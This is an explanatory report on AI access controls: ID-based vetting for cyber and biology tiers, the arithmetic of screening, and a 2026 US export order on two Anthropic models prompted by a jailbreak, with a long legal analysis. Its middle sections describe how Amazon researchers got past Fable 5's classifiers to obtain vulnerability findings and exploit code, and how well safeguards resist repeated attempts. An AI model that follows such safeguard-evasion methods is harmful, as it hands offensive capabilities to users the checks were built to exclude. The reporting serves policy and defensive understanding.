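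An applicant who has proved their identity and has a genuine security job can still be refused access. In October 2026 Anthropic said it considers, among other things, the legal environment an organisation works in and the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. It bans Chinese-owned companies for much the same reasons, so a company's country can count against it even when no fixed rule excludes it. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region.

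Both companies continue to monitor users after approving them. Anthropic stores programme members' data to monitor for misuse, and by default people review the requests that its automated systems flag. On Google's Agent Platform, customers must switch on data sharing with Anthropic before using the programme. Some organisations have an exemption that lets them use the programme without any stored data, which leaves Anthropic with less to review. OpenAI can still block a vetted user's request or send it to a different model. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect the extra identification to prevent all misuse.

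### Trusted access for biology

OpenAI's biology schemes put more responsibility on institutions. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organisations, which must show that the research fits their mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, public health work and supervised teaching. The terms cover controls against misuse by insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access, and a named person to oversee use of the programme. The organisation must report any suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. In effect, OpenAI relies on the organisation's knowledge of its own staff, which an ID check can't provide.

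OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a separate family of models for more specialised research, in April 2026 for selected business customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists legitimate research and strong security among the conditions. Laboratories at US universities can now apply through their lead scientist. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. The lower one, Discovery, covers everyday work such as reading literature and planning experiments, while Research offers more capable models after a further review. OpenAI monitors Discovery more strictly than Research. This makes sense if the further review is reliable, but anyone approved by mistake would get stronger models with lighter monitoring.

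Anthropic's cyber programme leaves its biology safeguards in place at every tier. Anthropic does verify some scientists, but for access to a team plan. Under *Expanding support for scientists*, the head of a laboratory at an academic or nonprofit institution can qualify for the plan and add the lab's researchers to it.

Scientific credentials are useful evidence of competence and employment, but they don't rule out a dangerous project. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*). This is the company's own judgement. Still, confirming that these users were scientists would not have revealed the problem.

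The table compares the main tiers as they stood in late 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it is for | Added oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some general models | Hardware keys for individuals |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attacks and advanced research, with specialised models | Extra approval and security setup for GPT-6 Cyber |
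| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, incident response and confirming flaws | Stored data and human review of flags, with some exemptions |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised attacks and building attack tools | As for Defense, plus stricter account and device controls |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids | As for Red Team, plus centrally managed devices |
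| OpenAI biology research | Organisations | Biology work on general models | A named overseer and 24-hour reporting |
| GPT-Rosalind Discovery | Organisations | Everyday life science | Stricter monitoring than Research |
| GPT-Rosalind Research | Organisations, after further review | Frontier biology | Lighter monitoring than Discovery |

### The arithmetic of screening

Checks that make few mistakes can still turn away far more honest users than malicious ones, because malicious users are rare. Suppose that 1,000,000 people apply to use a model and 100 of them are malicious. The check catches 80% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 1% of the others:

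malicious applicants stopped: 0.80 × 100 = 80

legitimate applicants refused: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

The provider still admits 20 malicious applicants, and it refuses about 125 legitimate people for each malicious one it stops. A refusal by itself is therefore very weak evidence that an applicant is malicious.

The provider could instead check only people who want a high-risk capability, such as help with building attack tools. If 10,000 users apply, including 50 of the 100 malicious users, a check with the same error rates would stop 40 malicious applicants and refuse about 100 legitimate ones, or 2.5 for each malicious applicant stopped. The other 990,000 users would never have to show a document. But the remaining 50 malicious users would also go unchecked, so the provider would have to rely on the general model's ordinary safeguards to limit what they can do.

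The ratio improves because malicious users are more common in the smaller group, not because the group is small. If *p* is the malicious share of applicants, *c* the share of malicious applicants the check catches and *f* the share of legitimate applicants it refuses, then

legitimate refusals per malicious applicant stopped = *f*(1 − *p*) / (*cp*)

In the example, the malicious share *p* rises from 0.01% to 0.5%. If malicious users had no special interest in the high-risk capability, only about one of the 10,000 applicants would be malicious, and the check would still refuse about 125 legitimate users for each malicious one it stopped. The higher concentration of malicious users also makes a tougher check more practical. A check that caught 90% of malicious applicants but refused 5% of the others would stop 45 and refuse about 498, or 11 for each one stopped. That is worse than the weaker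 check's 2.5 but much better than the 125 from checking everyone.

Allowing repeat attempts lets more malicious applicants through but refuses fewer legitimate ones. The first effect is a reason for OpenAI to restrict retries, and the second is a reason for Anthropic to allow them. If attempts were independent, a malicious applicant with a 20% chance of passing each one would have a 1 − 0.8³ = 49% chance of passing at least once in three tries, while the number of legitimate people refused in the million-person example would fall from 9,999 to about one. In practice, the attempts are not independent. Someone who took a blurry photograph will probably pass the next time, but someone whose name appears differently on two documents may fail every time.

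### Wrongful refusals and uncertain documents

In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a solo developer describes submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese when the name on their OpenAI account was in English. The check reported a mismatch and locked. The developer then changed the account name to match the English name on their passport, but the system did not allow another attempt.

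In another post, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company says they got into Anthropic's cyber programme easily, but OpenAI refused them access for personal research even though Persona's check succeeded. The researcher suspected a bug, but OpenAI may have applied an eligibility rule unrelated to the document. OpenAI told the researcher only that it could not verify their identity or that the account was ineligible. Complaints like these are examples of how a check can fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because people who pass have little reason to post.

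OpenAI has admitted to one larger problem, a technical fault in its verification process. It corrected the fault and removed Daybreak Blue access from the individual accounts affected. It apologised and invited the users to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access. Some of the removals may have been justified, because the fault may have let in people who should have failed verification. But legitimate users among them lost a working tool because of OpenAI's error.

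The rules are less clear for people with documents from unsupported countries. In *Organization Verification Policy*, a forum user asked whether a Russian passport disqualifies its holder regardless of where they live. OpenAI's current rules appear to exclude the passport itself, but it is unclear whether a Russian in Berlin could use a German residence permit instead. A Russian or Iranian emigrant cannot tell from Anthropic's phrase "most countries" whether their country is included.

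Some people never reach an identity check. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a virologist in Taiwan reports that OpenAI's model refused to answer research questions asked from a personal account. OpenAI's biology programme accepts only organisations, and the virologist's university had no institutional account to apply through. A provider that counted only failed applications would not count this researcher.

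## Applying a nationality rule: the June 2026 order on two Anthropic models

Anthropic had been checking some users' identity documents for about two months when the US Commerce Department ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using its two newest models. The order lasted 18 days, and for the first two weeks no customers, including US citizens, could use either model.

### From launch to shutdown

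Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public. When its classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation, blocked a request for help with hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to vetted members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) gives the company's early estimate that at least 95% of Fable sessions never switched to the older model.

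The government knew about the launch beforehand. Anthropic says that officials helped test Fable's safeguards and, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), that they explicitly approved the release. But the two sides were already in dispute over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Citing the Washington Post, Herrera and Nolan add that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US electronic intelligence, was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. The jailbreak may therefore have triggered the order without being its only cause.

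Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells Claude through its cloud, found the jailbreak within two days of the launch. Their prompts got Fable 5 to point out vulnerabilities in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan's sources say it came up during a White House call about something else. A source in POLITICO's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) says Amazon was answering a request for feedback. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

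An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The caller cited a national security threat but gave no details. Anthropic left the models running. Commerce's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, describes the 90 minutes as the time allowed to comply with the letter. But on Axios's timeline, the 90 minutes ended almost three hours before the letter arrived.

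Officials and Anthropic disagree about whether the company could have avoided the order. A senior White House official told POLITICO that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged and that the company got only a deadline. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) recounts that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. A source close to the company denied this in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). All of these people except Sacks spoke anonymously, and Sacks was passing on what others had told him.

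### Who the letter excluded

The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes this passage and adds that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.

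US permanent residents are not "foreign persons", so the ban should not have applied to them. However, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) described a rule that admitted only US citizens. If remote use counts as an export, as Commerce assumed, the words "any destination" also covered Americans abroad. Only people in the United States who were citizens, permanent residents or protected persons clearly needed no licence.

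Anthropic had no way to identify these people in real time. Its ID checks covered only some users and did not always establish citizenship. To keep the models running for Americans, it would have needed proof of status from every user and a reliable location for every session. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. For API requests, the company often had no individual to ask. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no time to build a new check and faced criminal penalties for mistakes, so it disabled both models for everyone.

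Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may never have expected the company to sort its users by nationality. According to a US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Amodei phoned Lutnick after realising that the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal. If so, the nationality rule was a means of shutting down a product. Export law gave Commerce power over foreigners' access, and using that power fully also cut off Americans. Consistent with this, another official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences. Those defences would have to withstand American hackers as well as foreign ones.

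### What business customers would have had to do

A nationality rule also covers people who never log in to Claude. Suppose an insurer in Ohio has a tool that sends every proposed software change to the newest Claude model for review. An engineer in the Ohio office who is on a work visa submits one change, and a contractor in Poland submits another. Neither has a Claude account, but both read the model's answers. In Commerce's view of the law, the contractor's use would be an ordinary export. The engineer's would be a "deemed export", the legal term for releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. The insurer also uses an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself using the model, to review old code. The agent has no nationality, so the insurer would have to find out who set its task and who reads the results.

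Another law firm's note, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes the work involved. A company would have to find every internal tool, agent and customer product that calls the model. Searching its code for "Fable" and "Mythos" might miss some, because a program can call a model by an alias or switch to another model when the first one fails. Some requests also go through a cloud platform or a supplier that does its own routing. The company would then need to work out which foreign employees, contractors and affiliates could use each tool, and block or redirect their requests. Greenberg Traurig also recommends recording when access stopped and which model replaced the original.

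Matching people to requests could be the hardest part. An employer may know who holds a visa, but a software tool may send every request under one API key, so the logs identify only the company. The insurer could issue separate keys to its staff and check each person's status, or it could cut off everyone's access, as Anthropic did.

Customers avoided most of this work because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, but they had to deal with an outage. Opus 4.8 was available as a substitute, although Greenberg Traurig warns that a company may need to check a new model against its customer contracts and data-handling rules before switching.

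Spencer Fane argues that ordinary contracts did not provide for a suspension of this length. It lasted too long for the credits that compensate for a brief outage, but perhaps not long enough to let a customer end the contract. The firm advises customers to negotiate for lower fees during a forced suspension and for help moving to another model. It also suggests that suppliers should have to disclose any threatened export order, because Commerce gave Anthropic's customers no notice.

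### The dispute over the danger

The official reason for the order, according to Dawn's report on the letter, was the risk from foreign military intelligence, but the Bloomberg report in News Times says that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. The two accounts are consistent if the letter named a risk without offering evidence for it. Anthropic also said that the letter gave no specific details.

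The evidence might have concerned Chinese access to Mythos. Albergotti reported, citing one anonymous source, that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to the model. This would explain a rule against foreigners better than a jailbreak does. But a single unnamed source is weak support, and Anthropic says that officials did not raise Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the export controls.

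In public, the government's defenders talked mostly about the jailbreak. Sacks argued that Fable's safeguards kept the hacking abilities of Mythos out of a consumer product. He said Anthropic itself had lobbied the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so a way past those safeguards could hardly be trivial. Officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the model's full cyber abilities. A White House official told POLITICO that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings.

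Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets the model to do something its safeguards block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. The company put Amazon's technique in the minor category and said it amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

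To support this, Anthropic tried the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, all identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the code to exploit the one flaw, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its older and smaller models. Kimi's result is relevant to the official reason for the order, because if a Chinese model can do the same work, withholding Fable 5 would not deny Chinese military intelligence the ability that Amazon demonstrated.

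The company running these tests had a lot of money at stake, but outside experts supported it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any normal defender would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter urging the government to lift the restrictions.

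Anthropic's comparison shows that the answers in Amazon's report were not especially dangerous, since weaker models could give them. It does not rule out that the same technique might have drawn more out of Fable 5 on a harder problem, one that GPT-5.5 would fail and Mythos would solve. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no such abilities. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests. Those tests could help settle the question. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of the House of Representatives asked Lutnick to explain the evaluations behind the order and to say whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

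The two sides had no agreed scale for measuring a jailbreak. Anthropic has since proposed one, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack still requires and how easily people can find the technique. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right, and high on the second if the government's claim that the technique opened up everything is true.

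### The partial return and the lifting of the order

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, the company wanted to prove that it had already solved the problem, but the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing body, judged its changes insufficient. Anthropic later wrote that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards can still have a specific weakness.

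On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations. The letter, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted the organisations "and their foreign national employees", as well as Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Companies on the list did not have to sort their employees by nationality, which removed much of the difficulty that the insurer in Ohio would have faced. The exemption mentioned employees but not contractors, though, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

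The model with fewer safeguards came back first, while Fable 5, the version that Anthropic had made safer for the public, stayed offline. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, took this as a sign that the government was still wary of making the technology broadly available, even with added limits. The decision makes sense if officials trusted the vetting of users more than they trusted the classifiers.

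Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about significant jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Spencer Fane notes that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter did not define a breach or promise the company a hearing.

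During the suspension Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it gives little idea of how well Fable 5 would resist a different one. An attacker might also succeed by trying repeatedly. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Anthropic says that the rare answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. Repeated attempts would also give the company more chances to notice the attacker, and since the launch it has kept Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to help detect such attempts.

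During routine coding and debugging, the new classifier flags harmless requests more often than the old one did, and those requests go to the weaker Opus 4.8. As a result, users who had nothing to do with the jailbreak, and whom the nationality rule was never meant to exclude, got back a slightly less useful product.

Not all earlier users regained access to Mythos 5 when the controls ended. On 30 June Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to expand access for other domestic and foreign partners. Two days later, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the administration was blocking allies from the most powerful models. Commerce no longer required a licence by then, so these limits seem to have depended on Anthropic's willingness to wait for approval.

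### Government approval of customers after the order

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic negotiated. On 26 June, the day that Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that around 20 companies were admitted. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* cites a memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI added that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

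This restriction limited access to selected customers and did not involve citizenship checks. It was formally a request, but The Decoder reports that Lutnick had phoned Altman to warn against going ahead without approval from more agencies. Fable 5 was still offline, which gave OpenAI good reason to comply. The request also fits an administration official's statement to Axios two weeks earlier that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the government. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting software flaws. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, sees the clearance as formalising government approval of frontier models.

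In mid-July CNBC reported that the White House was taking over decisions about who gets early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, through a new cybersecurity programme called Gold Eagle. Other outlets disagreed about how far this had gone. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, wrote that Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak already needed approval for their partner lists. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* said only that future releases could require approval. According to Quartz (2026), the White House replied that it does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily. OpenAI's participation in June was voluntary in the same sense, but it still limited its launch to customers the government accepted.

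In August, the government presented a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders could not see which models it covers or which "trusted partners" get early access. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework calls for high-security storage and detailed logs of who uses the models, and that it was unclear whether foreign governments could qualify as partners. A foreign company hoping for early access therefore could not tell whether its nationality would count against it.

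As of December 2026, foreigners can again use Anthropic's public models, subject to the company's own rules on location, ownership and identity. The government still has a say in who can use the most sensitive capabilities, because Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier of its cyber programme with US officials. The Commerce Department can also bring back the licence requirement, and its letter of 30 June set no date for that right to end.

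## Finding legal authority: whether use of a model is an export

The Commerce Department based its June order on export law, which mostly deals with goods, software and technical knowledge that leave the country or reach a foreigner. Someone who uses Claude doesn't obviously receive any of these. They type a prompt and get text back, while the model stays in a data centre. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching the law to cover "mere usage".

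The government can justify the order only if four claims are true: the model is an item that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover, answering a prompt releases that item to the user, releasing it to a foreign person is an export, and the provisions Commerce cited allow it to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. Dawn reports that Commerce did not respond to questions about its authority, so outside lawyers have had to reconstruct most of the argument.

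### Whether a model is a controlled item

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* applies the EAR to every item in the United States and every item of US origin anywhere, with some exceptions. An item can be a physical commodity, software or technology. The file that holds Fable 5's weights very likely qualifies as software or technology.

Even when the EAR apply, an exporter needs a licence only if another rule requires one, usually through an entry on the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive items kept by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Neither Anthropic model had an entry. The only entry for model weights came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing.

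Commerce's letter also named the models rather than their weights. According to Mayer Brown, this was the first time the department had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. A drawing of a missile engine is technology because someone needs it to build the engine. Commerce did not identify anything that people need Fable 5 to develop, produce or use. The EAR's definition mentions "models", but Mayer Brown traces the word to at least 1996, well before AI models of this kind existed.

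The EAR exclude published software and information. Harvard Law Review says Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exception. But the public could only use Fable 5, not download it, so the exception fits an open-weight model much better. If a US company published weights as capable as Fable's, Commerce would struggle to use the EAR to stop people from sharing them.

### Exports and foreign persons

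Under the EAR, sending or taking an item out of the United States is an export, moving it from one foreign country to another is a reexport, and passing it to someone else within a foreign country is an in-country transfer. A deemed export happens inside the United States, and the Bureau of Industry and Security limits it to releases of technology or source code. The Bureau applies the same idea to releases abroad, which it calls deemed reexports, for example when a Polish company shows US technology to an Indian employee. The letter to Anthropic covered all of these kinds of transfer, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*.

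The term "foreign person" excludes citizens, permanent residents and protected individuals, such as refugees. It covers individuals and companies, and the University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* notes that it also includes international organisations, foreign governments and their diplomatic missions.

When a foreign person has links to several countries, the deemed export goes to the one where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed exports* explains this rule, which the table applies to people in the United States who receive controlled technology.

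| Person | Foreign person? | Deemed export to |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese student in Boston on a student visa | Yes | China |
| Chinese citizen in Texas with a green card | No | Nowhere |
| Citizen of both the United States and Iran | No | Nowhere |
| Iranian who later became a Canadian citizen, on a US work visa | Yes | Canada |
| Canadian who later became a permanent resident of China, on a US work visa | Yes | China |

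The Iranian-born Canadian counts only as Canadian under this rule. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that US rules on arms exports are stricter, treating a release as an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship. When someone's status is uncertain, BIS can depart from its general rule and look at their family, professional, financial and employment ties. An AI company that has seen only one of a user's passports knows almost nothing about their past citizenships or these ties.

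The last column made no difference under the June order, which covered foreign persons from every country. It would matter if Commerce wrote a narrower rule, such as one barring only Chinese and Russian nationals.

The student in Boston is clearly a foreign person. But Anthropic makes a deemed export to the student only if it releases technology or source code. Most of the legal criticism of the order concerns this point.

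### Whether an answer releases the model

BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a release has to reveal the technology, so "potential access" is not enough. Harvard Law Review argues that it is "a considerable stretch" to call an answer from Fable 5 a release of the model, because users never see its weights, architecture or source code.

The government has a stronger case for restricting access by some of Anthropic's own foreign staff. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers model weights the clearest fit for export control. He points out that the weights never leave Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the API. A control on weights alone would therefore affect foreign employees who work with them but not ordinary users. It might also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

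Three advisory opinions, in which BIS answers companies' questions about how the rules apply, also count against the order. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was not sending the customer any commodity, software or technology. It added that the provider did not have to ask about customers' nationality.

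In the 2011 opinion, BIS decided that a cloud company did not need deemed-export licences for the foreign citizens who maintain its systems, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) explains. Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud* notes that the opinion covered only customers' content on the servers, and that a foreign administrator's access to other controlled software or technology could still require a licence. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights might therefore need one.

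The third opinion is closest to the case of Fable 5. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS considered a service that lets people use a complete application on a remote server without downloading it. BIS concluded that the provider does not export the software, even when the application contains restricted encryption and the user is a foreign government. BIS still lists all three opinions on its website under *Advisory Opinions*, and companies across the industry rely on them.

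The opinions do leave Commerce some room to treat use of a model as an export. Each answered a question about particular facts, and the 2009 question concerned customers whose programs the provider could not see. Anthropic, by contrast, supplies the model and monitors its use. BIS also accepted in the 2014 opinion that "there may be export of technology" when someone uses software in the cloud.

Another objection is that the distinction the opinions draw makes little practical difference. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gives the example of Photoshop, which a foreign user can run on a US server just as they would on their own computer. The objection has more force for a model that can find software flaws, because an intelligence service that wants to break into a power company doesn't need the weights if it can use the model remotely. This supports changing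 the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule already covers remote use. BIS can change its interpretation, but some companies had relied on the old one for 17 years, and Commerce adopted the new one in a private letter to a single company.

The EAR's treatment of ordinary software creates a further difficulty. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. Giving a foreign person source code inside the United States is a deemed export, but giving them object code is not. It would be odd if the student in Boston could receive an entire program as object code without a licence but needed one to read the program's output.

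This exclusion applies only inside the United States, so it doesn't help a user in Warsaw. It is also unclear whether it covers model weights, which are no easier to read than object code. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to weights is probably a release of technology. If a court classed weights as object code instead, the deemed-export rule would not cover even Anthropic's foreign engineers in San Francisco.

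### Distillation and dangerous answers

Commerce could reply that a model's answers reveal enough to allow distillation, as Anthropic itself has complained. Harvard Law Review argues that people can also reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, yet the EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports.

Copying a model by distillation takes a huge number of exchanges, and a single answer reveals almost nothing about how to build the model. The risk of distillation might justify treating bulk querying by a rival laboratory as a release, but it is a poor reason to require a licence before a student can ask one question.

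Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, in which the model's answer is itself the controlled technology. Suppose Fable 5 writes working code for breaking into a server. If that code is necessary to develop or use hacking tools that the EAR already cover, it may count as technology, and Anthropic has clearly released it to the user. Under this theory, it doesn't matter whether the user has received the model. The theory also fits BIS's 2014 remark that a cloud service might export technology without exporting software.

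But the theory covers only dangerous answers. A student who asks for help with a French essay receives nothing the EAR control. To justify banning all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block dangerous answers, which the government and the company disagreed about. Harvard Law Review adds that the letter targeted the models, not particular outputs, and did not identify any controlled items that the outputs would help someone develop. It also argues that users have at most potential access to answers the model has not yet written.

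A court that accepted the outputs theory could still limit the order's effect on other companies. On Mayer Brown's narrow reading, BIS was concerned with these models' offensive abilities, not with AI models in general. On a broad reading, a US company with any AI product in the cloud might need licences for its foreign customers and for foreign employees who develop or maintain its systems.

### The two provisions in the letter

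Even if using a model is an export, Commerce needs legal power to require a licence for it. In Anthropic's case, it used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS tells a company that a specified transaction now requires a licence. The requirement takes effect at once, and BIS doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has regularly sent such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letters often come before a broader public rule. The Anthropic letter was unusual because it covered all foreigners worldwide.

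Commerce relied partly on section 744.22(b) of the EAR, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. The section allows the bureau to require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will serve a military-intelligence end use or end user in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or an embargoed country such as Iran.

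An end use means developing, operating, maintaining or otherwise working on listed military equipment that supports a military intelligence agency. Looking for flaws in a bank's software does not obviously qualify, and Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not say which end uses the models enabled. Commerce has an easier case if it relies on the end user, because then it only has to show a risk that an agency such as Russia's GRU will get the model. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities provide a factual basis for that concern. A different section covers civilian spy agencies.

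Canada, Germany and India are not on the section's list, but the June order applied to their citizens too. The best defence of this is the risk of diversion, since Russian intelligence could use an account in Berlin and Anthropic might not notice. But it could also use an American's account in Ohio, which the order did not cover. The section also refers to "specific exports", an odd fit for an order that covers every export to every foreign person. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for using these grounds to cover every foreign person regardless of country or end use.

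BIS reviews licence applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. That presumption makes sense for an application to supply the GRU, but it would apparently also have applied to a Canadian hospital that wanted to use Fable 5.

The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, may fill the geographical gap. It lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security, and Mayer Brown's account of it mentions no restriction to listed countries. In a Reuters report republished by Dawn, an export control expert said Commerce had never used the provision before.

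Four House members argued in a letter to Lutnick that section 4817 requires consultation between agencies and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology as emerging. If they are right, section 4817 could support a worldwide control, but only after those steps. Section 744.22(b) allows an immediate letter but concerns only certain countries, so neither provision clearly supports what Commerce did. Commerce could answer that Congress provided for interim controls because the full process takes time.

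Commerce had narrower options. The EAR also restrict how US persons may assist foreign militaries, sometimes even when nothing is exported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) extended these restrictions to certain activities that support military intelligence. BIS had already explained in its 2009 opinion that this part of the rules can cover cloud services if the provider knows what it is assisting, and that awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge. Commerce might have used these restrictions to stop Anthropic from serving Chinese military intelligence without claiming that an answer is an export, but they would not have covered a student whom nobody suspected of anything.

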